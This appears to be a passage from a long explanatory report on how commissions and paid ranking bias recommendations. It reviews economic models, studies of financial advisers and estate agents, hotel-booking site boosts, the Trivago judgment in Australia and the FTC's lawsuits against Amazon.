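The size of the commission also matters. *Competition for Prominence* studies a high-quality and a low-quality retailer competing for the top position. In two of the outcomes, the better retailer takes the whole market. If the intermediary's commission is low, that retailer has to price aggressively to stay on top, which benefits customers. If the commission is high, it can keep the position while charging a monopoly price. Shoppers see the better retailer ranked first in both cases, but they pay more when the commission is high.

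Armstrong and Zhou find that, on a price-comparison site where sellers advertise prices and customers check the cheapest first, prices are lower when searching is harder. Customers then stop sooner, so sellers gain more from being checked first and cut their prices to get there.

### What the answer depends on

| Situation | Effect of payment |
|---|---|
| Equally efficient sellers, and the adviser always recommends one of them | Harmless to the advice, though prices may rise |
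| One seller has lower costs, and the adviser cares about suitability | More total value, with somewhat fewer suitable matches |
| One seller has lower costs, commissions are hidden, and the adviser cares little | Too many customers get the cheaper product |
| Sellers differ in quality, and the best gains most from being first | Customers can gain, if the fee is low |
| Extra customers lead the favoured seller to improve its product | Customers gain if quality is cheap to improve |
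| Extra customers lead the favoured seller to raise its price | Customers lose |
| The product suits some people and not others, and one price has to fit all | The recommender may oversell it |

Several of the more favorable results depend on customers foreseeing the bias. In the earlier example, the adviser earns commissions of 60 and 20. Customers who think the adviser is impartial believe that a recommended product has a 75% chance of suiting them, and will pay 175 for it. Product A actually has a 65% chance and is worth 165, so the 70% of customers who buy it overpay by 10. Customers who understand the commissions would pay only 165, and the seller would bear the cost of the bias.

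Sellers have good reason to prefer naive customers. Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, find that when customers are naive about the conflict of interest, sellers raise both prices and commissions and charge nothing for the advice, so customers pay for it through the price of the product. Requiring customers to pay the adviser directly would help naive customers but could hurt wary ones, because commissions can give an adviser a reason to find out what each customer needs. Whether the requirement helps overall therefore depends on how many customers are naive, which can't be worked out from theory. In a later survey, *Financial Advice*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2012) conclude that conflicts of interest can turn advice into "a curse rather than a blessing", especially for customers who aren't wary enough.

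For commissions to cancel, the adviser must also always sell something. In an appendix, Inderst and Ottaviani let the adviser suggest buying nothing, which earns the adviser nothing. The adviser then recommends A only when q is at least 1 − fA/w and B only when q is at most fB/w. With w at 100 and both commissions at 40, the adviser tells the fifth of customers with q between 0.4 and 0.6 to buy nothing. If both sellers raise their commissions to 50, the adviser recommends a product to everyone. Equal commissions no longer cancel because no seller pays the adviser to suggest buying nothing. When commissions are hidden and the adviser cares little about suitability, both products sell too much.

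Disclosure also has to be complete. In the main model, with full disclosure and customers who draw the right conclusions, the best fine for unsuitable advice is zero, because prices alone would discipline the sellers. Inderst and Ottaviani don't recommend abolishing fines on this basis, noting that sellers can reward advisers in ways that a disclosure rule misses, such as training courses in expensive resorts.

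The assumption that most favours payment is that the low-cost seller charges as much as customers will pay, which is the only reason it can outbid its rival. Suppose that A, which costs 60 to make, sold for 70. It would be a much better buy than B, but it could pay the adviser at most 10. If B paid 50 and w were 50, the cutoff would be 0.9, and the adviser would send nine in ten customers to B.

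## What commissions do to human advisers

Inderst and Ottaviani's model assumes that advisers lean towards the seller who pays more. Researchers have looked for this bias in real advisers, mostly in finance, where regulators make sellers report what they pay. The worry dates back to at least 1967, when the chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in a speech that big differences in pay could influence salespeople's advice, "even subconsciously" (quoted in Christoffersen, Evans and Musto, 2013, *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?*).

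People often confuse three findings: products with higher commissions can sell more, commissions can change what advisers recommend, and that change can harm clients. Higher sales don't prove that commissions changed the advice, because a well-run fund company might both pay well and have funds worth recommending. A change in advice doesn't prove harm either, as the example of the new kettle showed.

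### Mutual funds that pay brokers more

The American broker Edward Jones could sell funds from more than 240 companies, but 95% of its fund sales came from seven "preferred" groups, which had paid it $82 million. Edward Jones paid a $75 million fine in 2004. Its sales were strongly correlated with the payments, but the case doesn't show what it would have sold without them.

Christoffersen and colleagues studied the whole US mutual fund market, using forms that funds filed between 1993 and 2009. Investors who buy a fund through a broker often pay a "load", a charge taken out of their investment. Among funds sold by independent brokers, the load averaged 2.77%, of which the broker received 2.30%. On a $10,000 investment, the load would be $277, and the broker would receive $230 of it.

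Funds pay brokers different amounts for ordinary reasons. Small fund companies and funds with poor recent returns, for example, pay more. The researchers therefore predicted each fund's payment from its size, type, recent returns and total load, and called the difference between the actual and predicted payment the "excess". They checked whether funds with a higher excess attracted more money.

Funds that paid independent brokers more also took in more money. The median fund had assets of $182 million and took in about $874,000 a month from investors who paid a load. Paying the broker an extra half a percentage point was associated with about $87,000 more, a rise of 10%, and cost about $6,100 in extra payments. Among "captive" brokers, who mainly sell one company's funds, higher pay was not associated with higher sales. We would expect this if payments sway advice, since captive brokers have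 fewer rival products to choose between.

Clients of the independent brokers also did worse. Each extra percentage point paid to the broker predicted a return about 0.5 points lower over the next year, compared with funds of the same type. Christoffersen and colleagues calculate that the average payment of 2.3% corresponds to a loss of 1.13 points a year, or $113 on $10,000. This assumes the pattern holds down to a payment of zero, but the test only compares funds that paid more than expected with funds that paid less.

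The main weakness is that nobody set the payments at random. A company may pay brokers more because it expects a fund to be hard to sell, and the fund may then do badly for the same reason. Allowing for recent returns barely changed the estimate for brokers as a whole, but Christoffersen and colleagues accept that unmeasured factors, such as advertising, could be involved. The forms cover funds, not clients, so they can't show what else a broker might have recommended to a particular client.

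How brokers are paid may matter too. Some fund managers share their revenue with brokers, often partly as a yearly fee that continues while the client stays invested. Some managers paid Edward Jones $7.50 a year on a $10,000 investment, and the payment rose and fell with the investment's value. Funds that shared more revenue attracted more money, but revenue sharing did not significantly predict lower returns once the researchers accounted for loads. They suggest this is because revenue sharing gives brokers a stake in how the investment performs.

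Their figures only weakly support that explanation. When they tested the two kinds of payment together, an extra percentage point of either predicted a return about 1.1 points lower. The estimate for revenue sharing was much less certain, so the true figure could be zero or as bad as the estimate for loads.

### The same bond at two interest rates

It is hard to prove that one mutual fund is a worse choice than another, because funds differ in many ways and clients want different things. *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) avoids this problem by studying bonds that are identical except for the interest they pay.

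These "reverse convertibles" last a year and pay a fixed rate of interest. If a particular company's share price falls below a set level, investors get shares in that company instead of their money back. On 30 June 2008, JPMorgan Chase issued two linked to Microsoft's share price. They had the same price and repayment rule.

| On $10,000 invested | Better bond | Worse bond |
|---|---|---|
| Interest to the investor | $1,125 | $900 |
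| Commission to the broker | $215 | $309 |
| Total cost to the bank | $1,340 | $1,209 |

Investors bought more than ten times as much of the worse bond. The bank saved $225 in interest on it, paid the broker $94 of that and kept $131. The maker of the overpriced kettle could offer a higher commission for the same reason.

An earlier draft, Egan's *Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (2014), gives fuller figures. It covers 3,066 bonds issued in the US between 2008 and 2012, of which 142 had a twin that was better or worse in this way. The better bonds paid 1.6 percentage points more interest on average, while the worse ones paid brokers 1.12 points more commission. Investors bought 16% more of the worse bonds.

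Buyers had no reason of their own to prefer a bond with a high commission. The bank paid the commission, both bonds sold at the same fixed price, and banks generally didn't advertise the bonds to the public. A buyer's tastes couldn't explain the choice either, since nobody is better off with 9% than with 11.25% on the same terms. If people had come across the bonds at random, they should have bought more of the better ones, because some who saw the worse bond first would have kept looking.

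Across all the bonds, an extra percentage point of commission was associated with about $447,000 more in sales, on an average issue of $1.64 million. Among the twins, the difference was smaller, about $142,000, and a higher interest rate didn't detectably increase sales.

This is the clearest evidence in finance that payment changes advice and that the change costs clients money. But it is incomplete, because sales totals don't show whether a broker who sold the worse bond could also have offered the better one. The twins are also a small part of a small market, whose buyers are typically wealthy. High commissions on poor deals also occur elsewhere. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling more expensive annuities, which are contracts that turn savings into an income, according to the abstract of a 2022 article by Egan, Ge and Tang listed by Harvard Business School.

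Commissions were only part of the problem. Egan used the sales data to estimate a model in which clients can buy only what a broker shows them, and looking further takes time and effort. In the 2014 draft, giving the model's brokers the same interests as their clients raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by 0.8 percentage points. This made searching easier, but clients still had to search, which Egan calls the main difficulty in this market.

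### When Chile narrowed the gap

A change in commissions tests more directly whether payment changes advice. Alcalde and Vial (2020), in *Intermediary Commissions in a Regulated Market with Heterogeneous Customers*, studied one such change in Chile, where people who retire choose between buying an annuity from an insurance company and gradually withdrawing their pension savings. Retirees can decide alone, hire an independent adviser, or use an insurance company's sales agent. The regulator sets the commission, and the retiree pays it.

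Until late 2008, advisers and agents earned 2.5% of a retiree's savings if the retiree chose an annuity and nothing for withdrawals. The regulator cut the annuity commission to 2% that autumn. In April 2009 it added a 1.2% commission for withdrawals, but only for independent advisers. On savings of $100,000, the extra commission an independent adviser earned for an annuity therefore fell from $2,500 to $2,000, and then to $800.

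Alcalde and Vial analysed the choices of 82,401 people who retired between August 2004 and June 2012. Before the changes, about 90% of those who used an adviser or agent chose an annuity. After April 2009, the share among advisers' clients fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for.

Advisers' clients had to pay the new commission on withdrawals, yet more of them chose withdrawals. The added cost alone should have reduced withdrawals, so the increase suggests that the advisers changed their advice.

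The timing is a serious weakness because the changes came during the financial crisis, when annuity rates were falling and the rate used to calculate withdrawals was rising. The researchers adjusted for these rates, but they had no comparison group unaffected by the changes. With the fullest set of adjustments, the share choosing annuities after April 2009 fell by 5.4 percentage points among advisers' clients and by 4.9 points among people who chose without help, though the second estimate is less certain. At face value, these estimates would mean that advice explains almost none of the fall among advisers' clients.

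Alcalde and Vial suggest that the mix of people in each group changed. Someone who already wanted withdrawals had less reason to hire an adviser once it cost 1.2%, and would now be counted among those who decided alone. The sales agents, by comparison, got no new commission. Annuity choices rose by about 4 points among their clients while falling among the advisers' clients, as one would expect if commissions drive advice.

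The study doesn't show whether anyone was better off, because an annuity suits some people and not others, and the data don't identify who ended up with the wrong product. Alcalde and Vial also built a model in which less biased advice can hurt customers. In the model, customers who trust advisers more are less sensitive to price, so sellers charge more. In many of their simulations, customers did better if the regulator raised the lower commission than if it cut the higher one. In the Chilean data, however, advisers' clients became more sensitive to annuity rates after April 2009.

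### Advisers who buy what they sell

In Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar's *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), trained testers posed as clients and brought advisers different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that an adviser could profit from, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others were portfolios that advisers had a financial reason to change, such as low-fee index funds, which track the market.

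The advisers often encouraged the profitable mistakes. They pushed actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments for a higher fee, even when the client already had a cheap and well-diversified portfolio. The researchers decided which portfolio each client brought, so the advice can't be explained by advisers attracting clients who already liked expensive funds. But the researchers didn't vary the advisers' pay, so they can't rule out that the advisers gave this advice because they sincerely believed in active management.

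*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compares Canadian advisers' own investments with those of their clients. If advisers recommend expensive funds only for the commission, we would expect them to keep their own savings in cheaper investments.

Linnainmaa and colleagues' 2018 draft describes records from two firms between 1999 and 2013, covering 3,276 advisers with personal portfolios and about 488,000 clients. The advisers could recommend any mutual fund and had no legal duty to put clients first. The funds in their own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, compared with 2.36% for the funds in their clients' portfolios. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they would have from passive investments with similar risk, and the advisers did slightly worse than their clients.

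Advisers don't seem to have held expensive funds just so they could tell clients "I own this myself". Clients couldn't see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser chose to show it, and advisers with a lot of their own money at stake invested even more like their clients. Advisers also kept buying expensive, actively managed funds after they had left the industry and no longer had clients to persuade. Advisers did earn commissions on their own purchases, but even counting those as a discount, their returns were close to their clients' returns.

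Most of these advisers were probably wrong about investing and believed in the advice they gave. This is the strongest evidence against blaming commissions for bad advice. In 2015, the US government estimated that ending conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. The gain could be smaller if many advisers would recommend the same funds anyway.

These findings have limits. The two firms handled about 5% of the assets in their part of the Canadian market, and Canadian financial firms helped to fund the research. Advisers and clients matched closely on average but less closely as individuals, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.29 between an adviser's trading habits and those of the adviser's own clients. *Costly Financial Advice*, a 2015 draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues, also found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves.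 Mistaken beliefs about active management can't explain Egan's twin bonds, because a broker can't sincerely think that a 9% bond is better than its 11.25% twin.

### Where the beliefs come from

Commissions can affect which advisers stay in business, even if all of them are sincere. Suppose one new adviser believes in cheap index funds and another in expensive active ones. If active funds pay higher commissions, the second adviser earns more from the same number of clients and is more likely to still be in business after ten years. Commissions would then have raised the cost of advice without changing either adviser's beliefs.

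Linnainmaa and colleagues consider whether firms deliberately hire people who will give sincere but expensive advice. They argue that this doesn't fit their sample, because these advisers ran their own businesses and the firms did little more than check their licences. But the market still determined which advisers stayed in business, and it can favour the same people that such a firm would hire. Schoar, who worked on the study with the disguised clients, told Congress that when clients know little about finance, honest advisers may struggle to compete with those who exaggerate.

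Commissions might also shape what advisers believe once they are in the job. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, people who worked for one side came to give estimates that favoured it, even in private. The Canadian evidence supports this less, since advisers' trading did not change systematically from before they joined the industry to when they left. It therefore seems more likely that the job selects people who already hold such beliefs than that it changes what they believe, but advisers could also have picked up the industry's ideas before they joined. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare who becomes an adviser, and who stays one, under different kinds of pay.

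If commissions tempt advisers to give advice they know is poor, the advice should improve soon after commissions end. If commissions mostly determine who survives as an adviser, the advice would improve slowly, as different people entered the business and stayed.

### Estate agents and doctors

The same test gives the opposite result for estate agents. Levitt and Syverson (2008), as summarised by Linnainmaa and colleagues, found that agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more.

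Commissions can also lead real estate agents to recommend selling too soon, which is a slightly different problem from favoring products that pay more. Suppose an agent earns 1.5% of the sale price, and waiting another month would bring in an extra $10,000. The client would gain $9,850 and the agent $150, for a month of extra viewings. The agent has good reason to recommend the first decent offer. An agent selling their own home would gain the full $10,000, which is worth waiting for. So agents seem to know that waiting pays, and to act on it more often for themselves than for their clients. Comparing the two kinds of sale would mislead if agents tended to own homes that were easier to sell at a high price.

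Alcalde and Vial list housing, medicine and car repairs among the fields in which researchers have documented biased advice. A doctor who prescribes a drug because its maker paid for a dinner is giving biased advice, but the patient's health suffers only if another drug would have worked better or had milder side effects. If the two drugs work equally well and the prescribed one costs more, the harm is to whoever pays the bill, which may be an insurer or the taxpayer.

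### How far each study gets

| Study | Is payment correlated with advice? | Does payment change advice? | Is the client worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoffersen and colleagues | Yes, for independent brokers | Probably, but payments weren't random | Probably, through lower returns |
| Egan | Yes | Very likely, since buyers had no reason to prefer high commissions | Yes, by 1.6 points of interest on average |
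| Mullainathan and colleagues | Advice matched the advisers' financial interests | Not tested | Probably, through higher fees |
| Alcalde and Vial | Yes | Probably, but the financial crisis blurs the result | Not measured |
| Linnainmaa and colleagues | Not the main question | Mostly no, judging by advisers' own investments | Yes, compared with passive investing |
| Levitt and Syverson | Not tested directly | Probably, judging by agents' own homes | Yes, through lower sale prices |

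None of these studies shows what the same clients would have done without an adviser, and that comparison could show that they were better off with one, even one paid by commission. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that clients may be paying for more basic help, such as deciding how much to save. Suppose a broker persuades someone to move $20,000 from an account that pays nothing into a fund that returns 5% a year, when a similar fund with a lower commission returns 6%. The commission costs the client $200 a year, but the client still earns $1,000 a year more than before.

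## What paid ranking does on travel, shopping and search sites

The effect of payment on recommendations is easier to see on websites than in brokers' advice, because anyone can save a page of search results but researchers rarely hear what a broker tells a client. It is easiest to see on hotel sites, partly because several of them often sell the same hotel at different prices.

### Paying for a higher place

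In *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023), the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority examined a large hotel-booking site that it doesn't name. In autumn 2020, the authority's program ran 785 searches in 68 cities and recorded 443,232 listings. It used a browser with no history, so the results were those the site shows to a new visitor.

Hotels could buy a better place in the site's recommended list by paying a higher commission. Members of a partner programme got a permanent boost, and hotels could also switch a temporary boost on and off. The 37% of hotels with a permanent boost filled 86% of the places on the first page.

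That could happen even if the boosts had no effect, provided popular hotels were more likely to buy them. The authority therefore estimated where a hotel with average reviews and an average price would appear in a city with many hotels.

| | Estimated place | Chance of a place on the first page |
|---|---|---|
| No boost | 397th | 0.4% |
| Permanent boost | 257th | 1.6% |
| Temporary boost | 176th | 2.6% |
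| Both boosts | 114th | 8.7% |

Advertising a temporary discount moved the same hotel only from 397th to 359th. The estimates could be too high, because the site has data that the authority couldn't see, such as how often people click on a hotel or complain about it. Even if they are right, the money buys a limited improvement, since 114th place is still on the fifth page.

Price and review score had little to do with a hotel's position among the first 200 places. The number of reviews mattered more, probably because it reflects past bookings. New hotels therefore start at a disadvantage that a boost could offset, just as advertising helped JD.com find good new products. But established hotels were more likely to buy boosts. Among hotels that qualified for a permanent boost in large cities, the authority estimated that 82% of average hotels would have one, compared with 87% of hotels with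 twice as many reviews and 90% of those charging twice the price. Chain hotels were about twice as likely as others to buy temporary boosts.

These results give a little support to the idea that better sellers pay more. An extra point on the ten-point review scale raised the estimated chance of a permanent boost from 82% to 85%, and the site didn't sell permanent boosts to hotels with low scores. But the effect of review scores was weak compared with the effect of charging more.

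In the cities with the most hotels, 95% of first-page listings had a permanent boost. Boosts that nearly everyone buys mostly cancel out, as equal commissions do in Inderst and Ottaviani's model. Hotels still have to pay for them, because one that stopped would rank below its rivals.

### Boosts compared with discounts

A hotel that wants more guests can pay the site for a higher ranking or cut its price. To compare the two, the Danish authority asked 1,114 people to choose a Berlin hotel from a list of 50 real hotels, with real prices and photographs. All had said they were interested in staying in Berlin within six months. They had a chance to win 500 kroner (about €67) towards the hotel they picked and would have had to pay the rest, so they had some reason to care about the price.

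The authority made 30 versions of the list. In each, it randomly gave a fifth of the hotels a 10% discount, a fifth a boost of 10 or 20 places, and a tenth both. It left the other half unchanged. On the scale of the authority's statistical model, a boost raised demand 4.1 times as much as a discount. The ratio was 3.5 for a boost of 10 places and 5 for 20.

The site was advertising a permanent boost for 3 extra percentage points of commission. On a €100 room, that costs the hotel €3 per booking, while a 10% discount costs it €8.50 if its usual commission is 15%. Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2018), in *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, report extra commissions of up to 10 to 15%. Even at 10 points, the boost would cost the hotel only €1.50 more than the discount, and the experiment suggests the boost would attract far more guests.

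The guest gains €10 from the discount and nothing obvious from the boost, so the hotel has a reason to pay the site for a boost instead of giving the guest a discount. The authority didn't know the size of the site's boosts, and the boosted hotels in its experiment carried a marker that may have affected people's choices. The experiment recorded only which hotels people chose, so it can't show whether they would have enjoyed another one more.

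### Hotels that are cheaper elsewhere

A booking site earns nothing when a traveller finds a hotel there and then books it somewhere else. Hunold and colleagues tested whether this affects how sites rank hotels. They collected daily results from Booking.com, Expedia and Kayak for more than 18,000 hotels in 250 cities between July 2016 and January 2017, and tracked how each hotel's position changed with its prices. They accounted for discounts and for boosts the hotel had bought.

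When a hotel kept its Booking.com price the same but charged less on Expedia or on its own website, it moved down Booking.com's list. The same pattern appeared on Expedia. The effect was stronger for price gaps of about 10% or more. A hotel's place on one day had no systematic link to its later price gaps, which suggests that hotels weren't cutting their prices elsewhere because they were already slipping down the list.

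The hotel was as good a buy on Booking.com as before, so a ranking based only on how well each hotel suits the traveller, at the price on the site, would not have changed its position.

Commissions can distort a site's ranking even if every hotel pays the same rate. Suppose hotels A and B suit travellers equally well, and both charge €100 on the site and pay it 15%. A also charges €100 on its own website, while B charges €90 on its own. Of every ten people who choose A, nine book through the site, which earns €135. Of every ten who choose B, only five do, and the site earns €75. If the site ranks by expected income, it puts A first. Travellers who look only at the top result don't see B, which they could have booked for €90 on its own website.

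A site could also demote hotels deliberately to discourage them from charging less elsewhere. Many booking sites' contracts banned this until European regulators and parliaments began to restrict the bans. Booking.com promised competition authorities in 2015 that its ranking wouldn't "directly" take account of whether a hotel had complied with such a ban. Ranking by expected income is compatible with that promise, and Hunold and colleagues' results fit either explanation. In both cases, a hotel learns that a lower price on its own website will make it less visible on the booking site, so it has a reason to raise that price.

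*Impact of OTA Bias and Consolidation on Consumers* (Edelman, 2017) describes harsher penalties. During 2016 Expedia greyed out some hotels that offered lower prices elsewhere and removed their photographs. One data company counted about 500 of these hotels in the spring and 1,500 by September. Expedia stopped that month, saying the practice "was not improving the overall consumer experience". Its general defence was that hotels naturally lose business on the site if they don't offer their best rates there. Edelman replied that a site trying to help travellers would show them where the lower price was.

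The American Hotel & Lodging Association (AHLA), the US hotel industry's trade body, paid Edelman for this work. AHLA (2017) released the report and called on regulators to act. Edelman writes that the association had no right to approve or change the text, but hotels gain from a report that blames booking sites for high fees. Some of the evidence comes from press reports and telephone interviews with people in the industry.

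The Danish data also fit poorly with Edelman's claim that large chains, having negotiated lower commissions, often ranked below independent hotels that paid the full rate. On the site the Danish authority studied, chain hotels ranked higher than otherwise similar independents. But that was a single site a few years later, and the authority couldn't see each hotel's basic commission, so Edelman may still have been right about other sites.

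### Trivago's green price

Trivago compares the prices that different booking sites charge for the same hotel. For each hotel, it showed one offer in large green type and three others beside it in smaller type. Booking sites bid for visitors and paid Trivago a fee for each click on their offer. Trivago didn't show offers whose fee fell below a minimum.

In 2018 the consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Trivago for misleading travellers. Trivago's television ads had promised "your ideal hotel for the best price". The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) gives a rare account of how a commercial ranking system works, because experts for both sides analysed Trivago's data.

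In 66.8% of listings, the green offer was more expensive than another offer for the same hotel. When the green offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher fee for Trivago than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time.

The experts disagreed about whether price or the fee mattered more. Mr Bajanov examined how the offers that had won the green spot differed from the others, and found that the fee accounted for 53% to 59% of the difference and price for about 1%. Professor Parkes instead changed the prices and fees to see how the winners would change, and found that price had a weight of 46% to 60% and the fee 34% to 45%.

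Parkes explained the gap with an analogy. If all the apartments in a neighbourhood cost about the same, natural light will seem to matter far more than price in which ones people rent, but only because nobody visits an overpriced apartment. Similarly, booking sites needed a low price to have any chance of winning, and the fee then decided between them. The judge saw no need to choose between the methods because the fee was a very significant factor in both.

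Other sites also describe payment as a kind of tie-breaker. Travolution's *MoneySavingExpert highlights sites that allow commercial factors to determine ranking* quotes Expedia as saying that higher-paying properties appear above others "with a similar offer". How much this harms users depends on how similar the offers are. On Trivago, the green price was within 1% of the cheapest in 63% of listings, but more than 10% above it in about one in nine.

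Parkes also made a version of Nelson's argument that payment reveals quality. In small samples of 27 to 30 listings, the more expensive green offers were more likely than the cheapest offers to include extras such as breakfast or free cancellation. Trivago's formula didn't include extras, so Parkes inferred that booking sites with better offers were bidding more. The judge didn't accept this, because nobody at the trial knew how booking sites chose their bids. Parkes also hadn't worked out whether the extras were worth the higher price.

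The court ruled that Trivago had misled consumers. Trivago lost its appeal in November 2020, as the regulator announced in *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*.

### Irrelevant ads on Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023. Their complaint, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, alleges that Amazon used to put relevant organic results first but now "litters its storefront with pay-to-play" ads, and that these ads steer shoppers towards more expensive products.

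The FTC also alleges that Amazon knew many of the ads were useless. According to Fortune (2023), the complaint alleges Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told executives at a key meeting to accept more "defects", meaning ads with little or no relevance to the search (MediaPost, *Amazon Flooded Search Results With Irrelevant Sponsored Ads, FTC Alleges*).

According to the FTC, Amazon accepted these ads because they brought in more money than it lost by making shopping worse. The mall owner in Hagiu and Jullien's model makes the same trade-off.

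Digiday reports another FTC claim, that shoppers are 46 times more likely to click on advertised products than on others. This is weak evidence of how much the ads themselves affect clicks, because advertised products often appear at the top of the page, and the others probably include many that hardly anyone scrolls down to see.

Amazon responded to the lawsuit by saying the FTC had confused normal retail practices with anticompetitive ones, according to RTTNews. Amazon (2026) later defended its ads by saying that its search results had come to favour older products with many sales and reviews, which kept newer and sometimes better products out of sight. For example, it says people who searched for phone cables saw cables that had been popular for years, and ads introduced them to portable chargers. In 2014, Amazon began testing software that predicts how useful an ad will be, and by 2019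 it was using the software for all ads in its store. It says that about 92% of ad placements don't go to the highest bidder. It also estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see ads for products they would consider than if it ranked ads by bid alone.

These figures compare one way of choosing ads with a worse one, so they don't answer the FTC's complaint about shoppers, which compares ads with the organic results they pushed down the page. The FTC says that ads had taken over the top of the page by 2017, two years before Amazon finished introducing its relevance software, so Amazon's ads could have been bad then and much better now.

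Amazon was responding to a second lawsuit, which the FTC (2026) and 22 states filed in August 2026. The suit alleges that Amazon overcharged advertisers by secretly inflating prices in its ad auctions. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* puts the alleged total at more than $20 billion. Amazon denies this and says the complaint offers no evidence of higher prices for shoppers.

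No court has yet decided whether the ads were irrelevant or harmed shoppers, because the 2023 case has not gone to trial. Judge John Chun dismissed a few of the states' claims in 2024 but let the case proceed (Fortune, 2024). In October 2026 Amazon asked the court to dismiss another part of it. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the two sides answered each other's latest requests on 25 November and that their replies are due on 23 December. Chun is scheduled to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027, though Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to keep that date (Law360, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*).

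The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has removed sellers' offers from the "Buy Box", the main route to a sale, if it finds the same product at a lower price elsewhere. The alleged practice resembles what Hunold and colleagues found at hotel sites. The FTC and the states say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust.

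### What a higher place does to a traveller's choice

Payment can move a hotel up a list without doing travellers much harm if they look carefully at the options anyway. Hunold and colleagues describe a study by Ursu (2018) that used random variation in the order of Expedia's hotels. Good hotels usually rank high, so without random variation it is hard to tell whether people choose them for their quality or their position.

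Ursu found that people were more likely to click on hotels near the top of the list, but once they had opened a hotel's page, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. Paying for a higher position can therefore get a hotel more clicks, but travellers still judge the hotel for themselves. The harm is that they never open better hotels further down. They could miss a lot of them, because on one booking site only 34% of people sorted or filtered the results.

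Moving up one place was worth as much to a hotel as cutting its price by $0.55 to $3.19. If each place counts equally, ten places are worth a cut of about $5.50 to $32. The Danish experiment implies a larger effect, with ten places doing as much as three and a half discounts of 10%, or about $50 on a $150 room. The Danish participants had only a possible voucher at stake, so they may have searched less carefully than people spending their own money.

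### What Trivago's users lost

The Federal Court of Australia's penalty judgment against Trivago, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), includes an estimate of what the company's paid ranking cost its users from December 2016 to September 2019.

Trivago's Australian users clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times, and 93% of those clicks were on the green offer. About 57 million were on a green offer that wasn't the cheapest. Trivago and the ACCC jointly estimated that people who booked these offers paid A$37 million more than the cheapest ones would have cost. Roughly 3% of clicks led to a booking, so the average overpayment was about A$22. Allowing for cancelled bookings reduces the total to about A$30 million.

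The estimate is rough. Trivago had no record of which offers included breakfast or a better room, so some people may have received something for the extra money. But the estimate also leaves out any cheaper offers that Trivago excluded because the fee was too low.

Trivago gained more than its users lost. It earned about A$1.70 for each click on a more expensive green offer, and would have earned 60 to 75 cents if the same people had clicked on the cheapest one. The difference over the whole period was between A$53 million and A$58 million. The booking sites paid those fees to compete for travellers who might otherwise have booked the same hotel through a rival. The court fined Trivago A$44.7 million.

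This is the closest website equivalent to Egan's twin bonds. The two offers were for the same hotel on the same dates, and the one that paid the recommender more was usually shown in green type. Without the fees, price would have been the main factor, so the no-payment baseline and the informed-choice baseline give nearly the same offer.

### Who pays for the boosts

Travellers could also lose if hotels raise their prices to cover the cost of boosts. Edelman gives the example of a family that spends $2,000 on a hotel, of which a booking site might take $500. The family would save less than that by booking directly, since Edelman reports that hotels' discounts for direct bookings were often about 5%, or $100 here. The site also helped the family find the hotel. In economic theory, hotels and guests share the cost of fees, in proportions that depend on how easily each can go elsewhere.

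Competition for a high place can lower prices. In Hunold and colleagues' model, a site that ranks hotels by expected income places those that attract more bookings higher. If hotels must charge the same price everywhere, they cut that price to climb the list, and travellers gain. But if they can charge different prices, they have a reason to charge more on their own websites, as hotel B would. The model keeps commissions fixed, and a site that could raise its commission as hotels competed harder might take back some or all of the travellers' gain.

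None of these studies measured what hotels would charge if no site sold boosts, so the Danish authority concluded only that it "may be detrimental" to consumers when sites encourage hotels to buy boosts instead of cutting prices.

### Why the findings can all be true

Paid ranking cost Trivago's users money, but JD.com's shoppers were better off when the platform took sellers' advertising into account. Gummadi found that Amazon's top sponsored products were mostly more expensive and worse than the top organic ones, while Amazon says its ads are increasingly relevant. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the ads with different things. The example below shows how one search for a phone charger might look, using invented values.

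| What the shopper sees first | Value to the shopper |
|---|---|
| The ad with the highest bid | 4 |
| The ad with the best combination of bid and relevance | 6 |
| The best organic result | 8 |
| A new product that the site underrates for lack of sales data | 9 |

If Amazon chooses ads by relevance as well as by bid, the shopper gains 2 compared with choosing by bid alone, the kind of improvement Amazon reports. But the shopper still loses 2 compared with the organic result, as Gummadi's findings would suggest. If advertising helps the site discover the new product, as it did at JD.com, the shopper gains 1 over the organic result, and all three comparisons could be true of the same site on the same day.

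A labelled ad is also easier to avoid than a paid boost inside a recommended list. Amazon labels its sponsored products, so a shopper who notices the label can scroll past them. Labels don't help everyone, though. Edelman cites a 2016 finding by the British regulator Ofcom that half of adults couldn't recognise the ads on a search engine. With a boost, the traveller can't see what the order would have been without the payment.

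However, a boost within the list may raise a bad option less than a separate ad slot would. The Danish authority points out that any hotel can reach the top by paying for a pay-per-click slot, whatever its normal ranking. A boosted hotel moves up from its normal ranking, so a poor one usually stays well down the list.

Finally, it matters whether people can and do compare the options. A traveller who opens a boosted hotel's page can look at the photographs, location and reviews, and go back to the list if they don't like it. Trivago's users could compare even more easily, because other prices for the same hotel were right beside the green one. Yet 93% of their clicks were on the green offer, perhaps because Trivago had told them it had already compared the prices.

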